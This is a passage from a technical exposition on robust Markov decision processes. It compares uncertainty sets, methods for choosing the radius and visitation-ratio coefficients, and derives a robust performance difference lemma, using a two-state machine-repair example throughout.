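$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\max(\alpha-v,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

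A *contamination* set mixes the nominal row with an arbitrary one, $P=(1-\sigma)P_0+\sigma P'$. The worst $P'$ puts all its probability on the state with the lowest value, so the worst-case expected value is $(1-\sigma)\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v]+\sigma\min v$, which can be computed without searching over $P'$.

For example, suppose a machine's next state is failed, worn or sound, with values 0, 5 and 10. The nominal probabilities are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, so the expected value is 7.25. For each set, the table gives the radius at which the worst-case expected value is 6.25 and the transition probabilities that attain it.

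| Set | Radius or cap | Failed | Worn | Sound | Largest ratio to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 3.00 |
| KL | 0.055 | 0.103 | 0.544 | 0.353 | 2.06 |
| Chi-squared | 0.115 | 0.092 | 0.567 | 0.342 | 1.83 |
| Capped ratio | 1.364 | 0.068 | 0.614 | 0.318 | 1.36 |
| Contamination | 0.138 | 0.181 | 0.388 | 0.431 | 3.62 |

The adversary does the same damage in one step in all five rows, but the failure probability is almost three times as high under contamination as under the capped ratio. A proof that depends on how often the agent reaches the failed state will therefore give different results for these sets.

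Contamination has a further peculiarity. If $\sigma$ is the same in every row, the robust Bellman equation reads

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\sigma)\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big\}+\gamma\sigma\min v.$$

The last term is the same for all states and actions, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Subtracting a suitable constant from $v$ removes this term and leaves the ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor $\gamma(1-\sigma)$. For the two-state machine with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.1$ in every row, the new discount factor is 0.81. Starting from W, the agent that always fixes has an ordinary value of 5.221 at that discount factor. Adding back the constant, 3.806, gives its robust value of 9.027.

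Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, cite this equivalence as a reason to regard contamination sets as very limited compared with general sets. The objection seems fair, because a contamination set affects the agent's policy only by making the agent less patient, and an impatient agent may well skip maintenance whose benefits come late.

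TV has a similar link to a smaller discount factor, but only when the lowest value is zero. Under that condition, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that the worst case over a TV ball of radius $\sigma$ equals $1-\sigma$ times the worst case over a capped-ratio set with $\kappa=1/(1-\sigma)$. The adversary moves the best $\sigma$ share of the outcomes to a state with value zero and leaves the worst $1-\sigma$ share. In the table's example, the capped-ratio value at $\kappa=1/0.9$ is 6.944, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 6.25. A problem satisfies the condition if it has a "fail state", which gives no reward and which the agent never leaves. In such a problem, the capped-ratio set gives the same worst case as the TV ball once the extra discount is applied, even though it rules out transitions that are impossible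 under $P_0$.

### Transitions that are impossible under the nominal model

Return to the row of W and raise its breakdown probability by 0.1, starting from three different nominal values. The radius must be at least as large as follows:

| Measure | From 0.01 to 0.11 | From 0.0001 to 0.1001 | From 0 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Contamination | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
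| KL | 0.169 | 0.597 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 1.01 | 100.01 | infinite |
| Capped ratio | 11 | 1001 | infinite |

TV measures how much probability moves regardless of where it goes, so a TV ball or a contamination set can allow transitions that never happen under $P_0$. The other three sets exclude such transitions at any radius because their definitions divide by the nominal probability. However, KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and nominal probabilities. A KL ball of radius 0.6 allows a breakdown to become a thousand times as likely, so two kernels with the same possible transitions can still assign them very different probabilities.

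KL and TV sets also differ in the repair row. Under the nominal model "fix" always works, so this row has a single possible next state, and every KL ball around it contains only the row itself. With a KL radius of 0.169 in all rows, the robust value of always fixing is 9.099, the same as if only breakdowns were uncertain. A TV radius of 0.1 in all rows allows "fix" to fail one time in ten, and the value falls to 9.019.

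Papers define the "total variation" set differently. Lu and colleagues observe that earlier work on sample-efficient learning with TV sets defined the distance as an f-divergence, which implicitly requires every transition possible under $P$ to be possible under $P_0$. This requirement is explicit in the definition by He and colleagues, while Chi and colleagues write the distance in terms of $P/P_0$, which is undefined where $P_0$ is zero. Lu and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences and drop the requirement.

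They also prove that the dual formula for TV above, with its minimum over *all* states, is correct for this wider set. For the narrower set, the minimum should cover only next states with positive nominal probability. The two formulas agree if the worst state always has positive nominal probability. Otherwise, a paper that defines the TV set narrowly but takes the minimum over all states in effect solves the problem for the wider set.

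The choice of definition can determine whether a theorem holds. Lu and colleagues show that over $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the robust values of any two states differ by at most the smaller of $H$ and $1/\sigma$, because the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst one with probability $\sigma$. Suppose the agent never leaves either of two states under $P_0$, and one gives reward 1 per step while the other gives 0. With $\sigma=0.1$ and 50 steps, the good state has a robust value of 9.95 under the wider definition. Under the narrower one, the ball contains only the nominal row, so the two values differ by 50 and the bound of 10 fails. The definition also determines whether a worst-case kernel can visit states that never appear in nominal data.

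Ruling out new transitions is reasonable if they are physically impossible. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) treats only nominal probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 as uncertain in its experiments. In one of them, a machine-replacement problem, a working machine cannot enter a repair state unless someone repairs it. Ruling out a transition is dangerous if its estimated probability is zero only because the log is short. No KL ball around an estimate of $p=0$ contains a model in which the machine can break.

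### A penalty in place of a limit

Instead of limiting the divergence, one can let nature choose any kernel and charge it for the distance. He and colleagues call this a *regularised* robust MDP; others call it penalised or soft. Nature minimises the rewards plus $\beta$ times the divergence at each step, so for an action in a given state the Bellman equation contains

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P}\Big\{\sum_{s'}P(s')v(s')+\beta\,D(P,P_0)\Big\}.$$

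For KL the minimum is $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^{-v/\beta}]$. This is the earlier dual with the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed at $\beta$ and the radius term removed, so there is no need to search over $\lambda$. He et al. give this kind of tractability as the reason for introducing the penalised model. For TV (in the wide sense) the minimum is $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\min(v,\min v+\beta)]$. Nature moves all of a next state's probability to the worst state if their values differ by more than $\beta$, and none of it if they differ by less. With a hard TV ball, nature could move at most $\sigma$ of probability in total.

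For fixed values, a hard KL limit with optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta=\lambda$ give the same worst-case distribution in any one row. But the optimal multiplier varies between rows and changes with the values, so a single $\beta$ corresponds to a different radius in each row.

The penalised value can also exceed what the agent would collect, because the objective adds nature's penalty to the agent's rewards. For example, when the agent always fixes and only the row of W is uncertain, a KL radius of 0.169 gives a robust value of 9.099, with $p=0.11$ and an optimal multiplier of 0.363 on the KL constraint. Setting $\beta=0.363$ gives a penalised value of 9.60, but nature now picks $p=0.124$, under which the agent would collect only 8.99. The remaining 0.61 is the penalty. The penalised value is therefore not a lower bound on performance. Subtracting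 $\beta$ times the expected discounted sum of divergences under the true kernel gives one, but this still requires some limit on the divergence.

### Choosing the radius

If the nominal row is an estimate from $n$ independent observations, statistics can supply the radius. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a standard choice, which they state for the sum of absolute differences. Halved to match TV, it is

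$$\sigma=\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true row then lies in its ball, so the robust value is a valid lower bound for every policy at once. For the machine, with two states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, 100 observations per row give a radius of 0.17.

The radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but the factor $2^S$ makes it grow with the number of states. With 100 states and two actions, the same 100 observations give a radius of 0.62, so nature can move most of the probability in every row. Petrik and Russell note that the whole dataset has to grow roughly with the square of the number of states to maintain the same confidence.

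In "Beyond Confidence Regions", Petrik and Russel argue that confidence regions for transition probabilities are larger than necessary, even when the statistical bounds behind them are tight. A confidence region protects against errors for every value function and every policy. To give a lower bound for one policy, the sets only need to meet a condition on the robust value function that the algorithm computes. Under that function, the worst row in each set must have an expected value no higher than that of the true row. Their method, RSVF, samples plausible kernels from a Bayesian posterior, solves the robust problem, adjusts the sets to the resulting value function and repeats. It may not terminate, but one can then use ordinary Bayesian regions for the rows that still fail the condition.

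Petrik and Russell tested bounds meant to hold 95% of the time on a problem with one uncertain row and five next states, using 200 simulated datasets. The bounds from standard and Bayesian regions never failed, so they were too cautious. RSVF's failed about 5% of the time, as intended. Using the estimated mean directly gave the tightest numbers but no meaningful guarantee. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark MDP, RSVF's bounds were much tighter than the others but also never failed, so RSVF was still more cautious than necessary.

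A small radius can give a false guarantee. The formula covers sampling error but not a mismatch between the tested machines and the deployed one. If the tested machines have $p=0.01$ and the deployed one has $p=0.11$, the set around the estimate excludes the deployed machine after about 290 tests. A radius that covers this mismatch has to be based on knowledge of how machines age, or on data from old ones.

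Too large a radius makes the guarantee worthless and can also distort the policy. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) includes the extreme case in which nature may choose any distribution at every state and action. Each action then leads to the worst state, whatever the data, so the agent can only compare immediate rewards. For the machine, "fix" and "wait" are both worth 1 from W, so the agent has no reason to prefer repair, just as with a radius of zero and a log without breakdowns. With the repair probabilities known, the TV radius of 0.17 around the estimate from that log gives values of 8.67 for "fix" and 7.82 for "wait".

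## The visitation ratio between models and when it is finite

When the machine's breakdown probability rises from 0.01 to 0.11, the discounted visitation of the broken state R grows by a factor of 10.1 for an agent that always fixes (from 0.00892 to 0.0901) and by a factor of 9.5 for one that always waits (from 0.0161 to 0.1525). These factors measure how much more often R occurs in the bad case than in the data a learner collects from the nominal machine.

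For a policy $\pi$, a kernel $P$ in $U$ and a state $s$, the quantity of interest is $d(P,\pi)(s)/d(P_0,\pi)(s)$. Its largest value over states is the *visitation ratio* between the two kernels. A guarantee for every policy and every plausible kernel needs the supremum over those as well:

$$C = \sup_{P\in U}\,\sup_{\pi}\,\max_s \frac{d(P,\pi)(s)}{d(P_0,\pi)(s)}.$$

The ratio excludes states that neither kernel visits. It is infinite if $P$ visits a state that $P_0$ never visits. It is never below 1, because the shares of visits under each kernel sum to one, so if the shares differ, some state must have a larger share under $P$ than under $P_0$.

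In the machine, let $p$ be the nominal breakdown probability, $p'$ another one in the set and $q$ the repair probability. Dividing the flow formula for $p'$ by the one for $p$ gives

$$\frac{d(P,\pi)(\mathrm{R})}{d(P_0,\pi)(\mathrm{R})} = \frac{p'}{p}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma+\gamma(p+q)}{1-\gamma+\gamma(p'+q)}.$$

The first factor is 11. The second is slightly below 1 because a machine that breaks more often spends less time in W, the only state from which it can break. This second factor is closer to 1 when repairs are fast, so "fix" has the larger ratio, although "wait" leaves the machine broken for longer under both kernels. The supremum $C$ is therefore 10.1.

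Why take the largest ratio over states, when an average would be smaller? Let $g(s)\ge 0$ be any quantity that a learner wants to keep small, such as its error in state $s$. Then

$$\sum_s d(P,\pi)(s)\,g(s)\;\le\; C\sum_s d(P_0,\pi)(s)\,g(s),$$

and no smaller constant works for every $g$, since $g$ may be zero everywhere except in the state with the largest ratio. The left side is what robust proofs have to control. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), for example, the lemma that compares two policies weights the old policy's robust advantages by the new policy's visits under the new policy's own worst-case kernel. Nominal data only give access to the right side.

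### Four ratios with similar names

Papers use "mismatch" and "coverage" for several ratios of this kind, and a bound on one does not always imply a bound on another.

He and colleagues define the closest quantity to $C$, the *supremal visitation ratio* $C_{vr}$, for problems with a fixed number of steps. It is the supremum, over policies, steps and states, of the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ under a policy's worst-case kernel divided by the same probability under the nominal kernel. Without uncertainty the two kernels coincide and $C_{vr}=1$. $C_{vr}$ determines how hard it is to learn a robust policy by interacting with the nominal environment.

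$C_{vr}$ differs from $C$ in two ways. It considers only the worst-case kernel of each policy, so some state may well be visited more often under another kernel in the set. It also compares the kernels at each step, which is stricter than comparing discounted visits. A discounted ratio is a weighted average of the ratios at single steps, so it can't exceed the largest of them, but it can be far smaller. For example, suppose that under the nominal kernel a part is new at the start, worn after one step and failed from the second step on, while under another kernel one new part in ten fails at the first step. At that step the failed state has probability 0.1 under the second kernel and zero under the nominal one, so the ratio is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted share of the failed state rises only from 0.81 to 0.819.

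The second quantity compares visits with the starting distribution. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call it the *distribution mismatch coefficient*:

$$D_\infty=\max_s \frac{d(P_0,\pi^*)(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the algorithm starts its runs. There is only one kernel here. The idea goes back to Kakade and Langford's 2002 work on conservative policy iteration, a method that changes the policy a little at a time. In its error bound, $D_\infty$ multiplies the average error of the fitted values. A policy may have learned very little about a state in which the algorithm rarely starts, and if the optimal policy spends much of its time there, the small average error hides a costly mistake.

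Agarwal and colleagues contrast $D_\infty$ with an older *concentrability coefficient*, which takes the maximum over all policies, including those that change over time. $D_\infty$ is never larger, because it depends only on the visits of an optimal policy. They also prove a lower bound showing that plain gradient methods cannot avoid some dependence on $D_\infty$, even with exact gradients.

Wang and colleagues carry the coefficient over to robust MDPs. Their $D$ is the largest ratio of visitation to the initial distribution over all states, all policies and all kernels in the set:

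$$D=\sup_{\pi,\;P\in U}\;\max_s\frac{d(P,\pi)(s)}{\rho(s)}.$$

Taking the extra suprema accounts for changes in both the policy and the worst-case kernel as an algorithm runs, but it loses the advantage of considering only an optimal policy.

A third ratio compares two policies under the same kernel. Li and colleagues use the largest value of $d(P,\pi)(s)/d(P,\pi')(s)$ over states, kernels and pairs of policies to analyse how their algorithm improves a policy. They use a separate coefficient, which compares two kernels under the same policy, to analyse how the algorithm finds the worst kernel for a given policy. This coefficient resembles $C$, except that either kernel may be in the denominator and both may come from the s-rectangular hull of the set.

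Finally, capped-ratio sets directly limit the ratio of single-step transition probabilities, $P(s'\mid s,a)/P_0(s'\mid s,a)$. This ratio describes only one of the many moves that state visits depend on.

For the machine that starts in W, with $p$ anywhere from 0 to 0.11 and a nominal value of 0.01, these quantities are:

| Quantity | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | One policy under two kernels, discounted | 10.1 |
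| $C_{vr}$ | One policy under its worst-case and the nominal kernel, step by step | 11 |
| $D$ | Visitation and the initial distribution | infinite |
| Two-policy ratio at $p=0.01$ | "Wait" and "fix" under one kernel | 1.8 |
| Single-step ratio | One entry of the two kernels | 11 |

The value of 11 for $C_{vr}$ comes from the first move, when the chance of being in R is simply the breakdown probability.

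The kernel and the policy often change together. An engineer may have a log from a nominal machine that someone always fixed, and want to know how an agent that always waits would do on an old one. The relevant ratio is the product of a two-kernel ratio and a two-policy ratio:

$$\frac{d(P,\pi')(s)}{d(P_0,\pi)(s)}=\frac{d(P,\pi')(s)}{d(P_0,\pi')(s)}\cdot\frac{d(P_0,\pi')(s)}{d(P_0,\pi)(s)}.$$

For R this is $9.47\times1.81$, or about 17. A bound on $C$ or $C_{vr}$ limits only the first factor, so limiting the second requires some condition on the policy that collected the data.

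"Coverage" can also refer to a goal for exploration. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) starts from a target distribution over states and actions and looks for the visitation that minimizes the largest ratio of target to visitation. The agent chooses how to explore under a single kernel. In a robust MDP, the corresponding target would be the visits under the worst-case kernel, which are not known in advance.

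### Starting everywhere

The simplest way to bound the ratio is to start the process in every state with positive probability. The discounted visitation of $s$ is $(1-\gamma)$ times a sum of non-negative terms, and the first term, for $t=0$, is the probability $\rho(s)$ of starting there. Dropping all the other terms gives

$$d(P,\pi)(s)\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s)$$

for every kernel and every policy. Applying this to the denominator of the visitation ratio,

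$$\frac{d(P,\pi)(s)}{d(P_0,\pi)(s)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{d(P,\pi)(s)}{\rho(s)}\;\le\;\frac{D}{1-\gamma}.$$

Since no share exceeds 1, $D$ is at most $1/\min_s\rho(s)$. The visitation ratio is therefore finite whenever $\rho$ gives every state positive probability. This holds for any uncertainty set, including one that is not rectangular or that allows transitions that never happen under $P_0$. The same argument bounds the two-policy ratio by $D/(1-\gamma)$.

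The bound can be loose, however. With 1,000 states, a uniform start and $\gamma=0.99$, it guarantees only that the ratio is at most 100,000. Part of the looseness comes from using one $D$ for all states. Suppose the machine starts in W or R with equal probability. For an agent that always fixes, the visitation of R is then 0.0585 under the nominal kernel and 0.1356 at $p=0.11$, a ratio of 2.3. $D$ is 1.9, because a machine that never breaks spends 95% of its time in W and starts there half the time, so the bound is 19. But the visits that rise are those to R, and with R's own numbers the middle expression in the inequality gives $0.1356/0.05=2.7$, which is close to the actual ratio.

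Changing the starting distribution also changes the problem that the agent solves. For compact, convex, s-rectangular sets, some policy is optimal from every starting state, so an exact solver loses nothing by the change. An approximate solver might, because a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on average over a uniform start in $S$ states can lose as much as $S\varepsilon$ from any particular state. This is why Agarwal and colleagues keep the algorithm's starting distribution $\mu$ separate from the state $s_0$ in which they evaluate the policy. Changing the start is also harder in practice on a real machine than in a simulator, which can start a run in any state, because someone would have to break the real machine to start it in R.

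The starting distribution gives less protection as the horizon grows, because the long-run share of time spent in each state counts for more. With equal starts in W and R, the ratio for "fix" is 2.3 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 7.0 at $\gamma=0.99$. It tends to 10.0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and in that limit only the long-run shares count. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) makes this point about problems where the objective is long-run average reward. Long-run shares don't depend on the starting distribution, so no starting distribution can keep them above zero. The paper compares two policies under one kernel, but the same difficulty arises with two kernels.

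The visitation ratio can be finite even when $D$ is infinite. A machine that always starts in W has $\rho(\mathrm{R})=0$ but spends some time in R, so $D$ is infinite. The visitation ratio is still 10.1, because the nominal machine breaks often enough by itself for R to appear in the data. Theorems that assume a finite $D$ do not apply to this machine unless one changes its starting distribution.

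### When the nominal kernel has to do the work

Without a random start, the ratio is finite only if the nominal kernel reaches every state that the other kernels in the uncertainty set reach. If the nominal machine never breaks, its visitation of R is zero. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 contains a kernel with breakdown probability $p=0.1$, under which an agent that always fixes spends 0.0826 of its time in R, so the ratio is infinite. It stays infinite for any positive radius, because the ball still contains kernels that allow breakdowns. The ratio can also be large when the nominal $p$ is small but positive. If the nominal $p$ is 0.0001 and the same radius raises it to 0.1001, the ratio is 918.

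New transitions leave the visitation ratio finite if they lead only to states that the agent already visits under the nominal kernel. With a total-variation radius of 0.1 in every row, "fix" can fail one time in ten. It never fails under the nominal kernel, so the single-step ratio for staying in R is infinite. But the visitation of R rises only to 0.0981 when $p$ is also at its worst, and the visitation ratio is 11.

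A kernel is irreducible under a policy if the agent can get from any state to any other in some number of moves. Li and colleagues assume this for every kernel in the s-rectangular hull of a compact set, so every state has positive visitation under every such kernel. Visitation changes continuously with the kernel, and a continuous function that is positive everywhere on a compact set has a positive minimum. Since visitation is a share and can't exceed 1, no ratio exceeds one divided by that minimum.

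The argument shows that the ratio is finite but not how large it is. It also fails for the set in the table above, where $p$ may be 0, because a machine that never breaks cannot get from W to R. Removing $p=0$ doesn't fix this, because the set is then no longer closed, and comparing $p=0.11$ with ever smaller values of $p$ gives arbitrarily large ratios. Li and colleagues need the stronger assumption because either of their two kernels may be in the denominator.

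If the nominal kernel is always in the denominator, as it is in $C$, only the nominal kernel needs to be irreducible, under every policy, and the other kernels in $U$ can be anything. The policies also form a compact set, so the nominal visitation of every state has a positive minimum over all policies. The machine with a nominal $p$ of 0.01 meets this condition, but the condition is harder to meet in larger problems. In a maze where the agent can stand still, a policy that always does so never leaves the first square, so the nominal kernel is not irreducible under that policy. If another kernel in the set can push the agent elsewhere, the ratio for this useless policy is infinite.

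Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, assume instead that for some $p_{\min}>0$ every policy visits every state at least a share $p_{\min}$ of the time under its own worst-case kernel. They describe this as complementary to the bounded ratio of He and colleagues. Their assumption keeps the numerator of the visitation ratio away from zero, but the ratio can still be infinite because the denominator can be zero. For example, when the nominal value of $p$ is 0 and the worst case is 0.1, every policy spends at least 8% of its time in each state under the worst-case kernel, so the lower bound holds even though the ratio is infinite.

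Bounding the ratio requires a lower bound on the state-visitation probabilities under the nominal kernel. If these are all at least $p_{\min}$, the ratio cannot exceed $1/p_{\min}$. Ma and colleagues suggest randomising the initial state to satisfy their assumption. This also gives the lower bound under the nominal kernel, because the probability of visiting state $s$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$ under every kernel.

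They also point out that their assumption is weaker than one in earlier work, which requires every entry of every kernel in the set to be at least some $p_{\min}$. Under that condition, every transition into a state has probability at least $p_{\min}$, so the visitation of each state after the first step adds up to at least $\gamma p_{\min}$, and the visitation ratio is at most $1/(\gamma p_{\min})$. But the condition also requires that the agent can move from any state to any other, or stay where it is, in one step. Even the two-state machine violates this, since a machine under repair with "fix" never stays in R.

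**No new transitions.** Sets based on KL or chi-squared divergence, or on a capped ratio, exclude transitions that are impossible under $P_0$. With finitely many states this is enough to make $C$ finite. Let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which any transition probability can rise, which is at most one divided by the smallest positive nominal probability. Every route into a state $s$ consists of a route without repeated states, which has at most $S-1$ moves, and loops that return to states along the way. Changing the kernel can multiply the probability of the loop-free part by at most $\kappa^{S-1}$. The loops at each state on the route multiply the discounted count of visits by a factor between 1 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ under either kernel. Hence

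$$C\;\le\;\frac{\kappa^{S-1}}{(1-\gamma)^{S}}.$$

For the machine, the bound is 1,100, while the true value is 10.1. The bound is extremely large for a problem with dozens of states, and this growth is not just an artefact of the proof.

### How small changes compound

A component starts at wear stage 0 and stays at stage 20 if it gets there. Under the nominal kernel, at each step before stage 20 it either moves up one stage or gets an overhaul that permanently prevents further wear, each with probability 1/2. It reaches stage 20 only if it wears twenty times in a row, which has probability $2^{-20}$. An uncertainty set that caps the single-step ratio at 2 permits a kernel in which the component wears at every step and is certain to reach stage 20. Visits to that stage are then $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ times as frequent as under the nominal kernel.

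Discounting doesn't reduce this ratio. At $\gamma=0.9$, a visit that begins after 20 steps has weight $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12, under both kernels, so the weight cancels in the ratio. The discounted share of stage 20 is about 0.12 under the second kernel and about $10^{-7}$ under the nominal one.

A cap of $\kappa$ on the single-step ratio allows the probability of being in a state after $t$ steps to rise by a factor of up to $\kappa^t$. To keep this factor moderate over $H$ steps, the cap has to be close to 1. A cap of $1+1/H$ keeps it below $e\approx2.72$, since $(1+1/H)^H<e$. For 20 steps, this cap is 1.05, which lets a breakdown probability of 0.01 rise to at most 0.0105, so the set is too small for an engineer who suspects that an old machine has $p=0.11$.

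The machine shows that a large cap can be harmless. It needs a cap of 11, but its visitation ratio never exceeds 11, however long the horizon, because a single unlikely move takes it to R and the next repair brings it back. The factors multiply only if reaching a state takes several unlikely moves in a row, so we can't tell from the radius alone whether the visitation ratio is acceptable.

He and colleagues give similar constructions for finite horizons. In a problem with three steps, six states and ten actions, a parameter $\beta$ controls how often the agent reaches certain states under the nominal kernel, and $C_{vr}=3+1/\beta$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. They also build a family of problems with $A$ actions in which $C_{vr}=2^{2A}$, which is again about a million for ten actions. In these problems, the agent has an exponentially small chance of visiting a critical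 state under the nominal kernel but a substantial chance under the worst-case kernel. Because a finite ratio can still be too large to be useful, they assume that $C_{vr}$ grows at most polynomially with the numbers of steps, states and actions.

### States where the ratio does not matter

A large ratio does no harm in a state where the agent's choice of action does not matter, such as a fail state, where every action has value zero. He et al. prove that for total-variation sets with fail states, the worst-case kernel never raises the probability of moving into any other state, because the adversary shifts probability only to fail states.

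Induction over steps shows that non-fail states are visited no more often under the worst-case kernel than under the nominal one. Both kernels start from the same state distribution. If every non-fail state is at most as likely under the worst case at one step, the same holds at the next, because each receives probability from states that are visited no more often and through transition probabilities that are no larger. The visitation ratio over these states is therefore at most 1. At the fail states it may be very large, or infinite if the uncertainty set allows transitions that the nominal kernel rules out, but the agent loses nothing by not knowing about those states.

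A small $C_{vr}$ is sufficient but not strictly necessary for the data to contain what the agent needs. Taking the supremum only over states where the choice of action matters would give a fairer measure of difficulty, but it would require knowing those states in advance.

The result for fail states does not carry over to KL and chi-squared sets. In the earlier example with failed, worn and sound states, the KL adversary raised the probabilities of both "failed" and "worn", while the total-variation adversary left "worn" unchanged. The policy must still choose actions in the worn state, which can occur more often under a KL set than in the nominal data.

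### The additive bound

Total visitation changes much less than these ratios suggest. Fix a policy, and let $\delta$ be the largest change in any row of the state-to-state kernel, measured as the sum of absolute differences (twice the total-variation distance). Then

$$\sum_s\big|d(P,\pi)(s)-d(P_0,\pi)(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta.$$

Li and colleagues prove this for successive kernels in their algorithm, and the same steps work for any two. Write $e_t$ for the sum of absolute differences between the two state distributions at time $t$. Both processes start from $\rho$, so $e_0=0$. One more step adds at most $\delta$, because the rows differ by at most $\delta$ and moving two distributions with the *same* kernel cannot push them further apart. Hence $e_t\le t\delta$. Weighting by the discounts gives

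$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,t\,\delta=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta,$$

since $\sum_t t\gamma^t=\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The bound needs no assumption about which states the nominal kernel reaches, but its accuracy depends on how long the effects of a changed transition last. In the machine with "fix", raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.11 changes the row of W by 0.2, so the bound is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2 for any two distributions. Total visitation actually changes by only 0.162, because each repair returns the machine to W and the effects do not last. If nobody repairs the machine, the bound is almost exact. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.001 then changes the row by 0.002 and total visitation by 0.0178, and the bound is 0.018.

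In that last case the visitation ratio is infinite because R's share rises from zero, though only to 0.0089. An additive bound limits how much probability moves, but it allows all of that probability to move to a state that had almost none. A small additive change can therefore produce a large ratio in the states with the least data.

Whether this matters when the agent spends so little time in those states depends on how the error there came about. Suppose a learner has an error $g(s)$ between 0 and 10 in each state, and training has reduced its average under the nominal kernel to $\varepsilon$. When $p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.11 and the agent fixes, 0.081 of its discounted time moves from W to R. The additive argument uses this actual change in visitation and bounds the average error under the new kernel by $\varepsilon+0.81$. The ratio bounds it by $10.1\,\varepsilon$. The additive bound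 is tighter when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.09. Below that the ratio bound is tighter, and it goes to zero as training drives $\varepsilon$ to zero, while the additive bound never falls below 0.81. The convergence guarantee of Ma and colleagues has a remainder of this sort, since more iterations reduce the error only to a level proportional to the largest total-variation distance between two kernels in the set.

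The ratio also gives little assurance in the wear-stage example. A learner with an average error of one millionth under the nominal kernel could still have an error of 8.6 at stage 20, because it spends so little time there. If the component wears at every step, the average error becomes 1.05. The learner needs data from stage 20 to correct its error there, but a million nominal runs would reach that stage about once.

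## How a bounded ratio yields robust policy improvement

Algorithms usually improve a policy step by step, by changing what the agent does in some states. The *performance difference lemma* expresses the resulting change in value in terms of how much the new actions gain in each state and how often the agent visits that state. For robust values, these are visits under the new policy's worst-case kernel, which a learner with nominal data doesn't observe. A bound on the visitation ratio limits how much they can differ from visits under the nominal kernel.

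### The lemma for one kernel

Fix a kernel $P$, an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$. Let $\bar A(s)=\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)$ be the old policy's advantage in state $s$, averaged over the new policy's actions. Then

$$\rho^\top V^{\pi'}-\rho^\top V^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(P,\pi')(s)\,\bar A(s).$$

The result goes back to Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper, and the proof takes two lines. By definition, $\bar A=r_{\pi'}+\gamma P_{\pi'}V^\pi-V^\pi$. Combining this with the new policy's Bellman equation gives

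$$V^{\pi'}-V^\pi=\bar A+\gamma P_{\pi'}(V^{\pi'}-V^\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V^{\pi'}-V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}\bar A.$$

Averaging over the starting state turns the inverse matrix into visits, as it did in the formula for the value.

To compute the gain from switching policies, we weight the old policy's advantages by how often the new policy visits each state. Under the nominal model, "fix" has an advantage of 0.805 in state R for an agent that always waits. An agent that always fixes spends 0.00892 of its time in R, so the switch gains $10\times0.00892\times0.805=0.072$, which is the difference between the two policies' nominal values.

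### The lemma for robust values

Let $U$ be compact and (s,a)-rectangular, and write $V_U^\pi$ for the vector of robust values. The robust action value is

$$Q_U^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in U}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_U^\pi(s'),$$

and the robust advantage is $A_U^\pi(s,a)=Q_U^\pi(s,a)-V_U^\pi(s)$. Write $\bar A_U(s)$ for its average over the new policy's actions, and let $P'$ be a worst-case kernel for $\pi'$. The robust lemma is an inequality:

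$$\rho^\top V_U^{\pi'}-\rho^\top V_U^{\pi}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(P',\pi')(s)\,\bar A_U(s).$$

Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, prove it (for costs, with the signs reversed) by following a trajectory of the new policy. The matrix argument also works. The new policy's robust value is its ordinary value under $P'$, so

$$V_U^{\pi'}-V_U^\pi=\big[r_{\pi'}+\gamma P'_{\pi'}V_U^\pi-V_U^\pi\big]+\gamma P'_{\pi'}(V_U^{\pi'}-V_U^\pi).$$

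Each row of $P'$ is one of the rows over which $Q_U^\pi$ takes its minimum, so the bracketed term is at least $\bar A_U$ in every state. To solve for the difference, we multiply the bracketed term by $(I-\gamma P'_{\pi'})^{-1}$, which has no negative entries, so the inequality still holds.

The two sides differ because nature responds to the new policy. The transitions that hurt the new policy most may be fairly harmless when judged by the old policy's values. In state $s$ the bracket exceeds $\bar A_U(s)$ by

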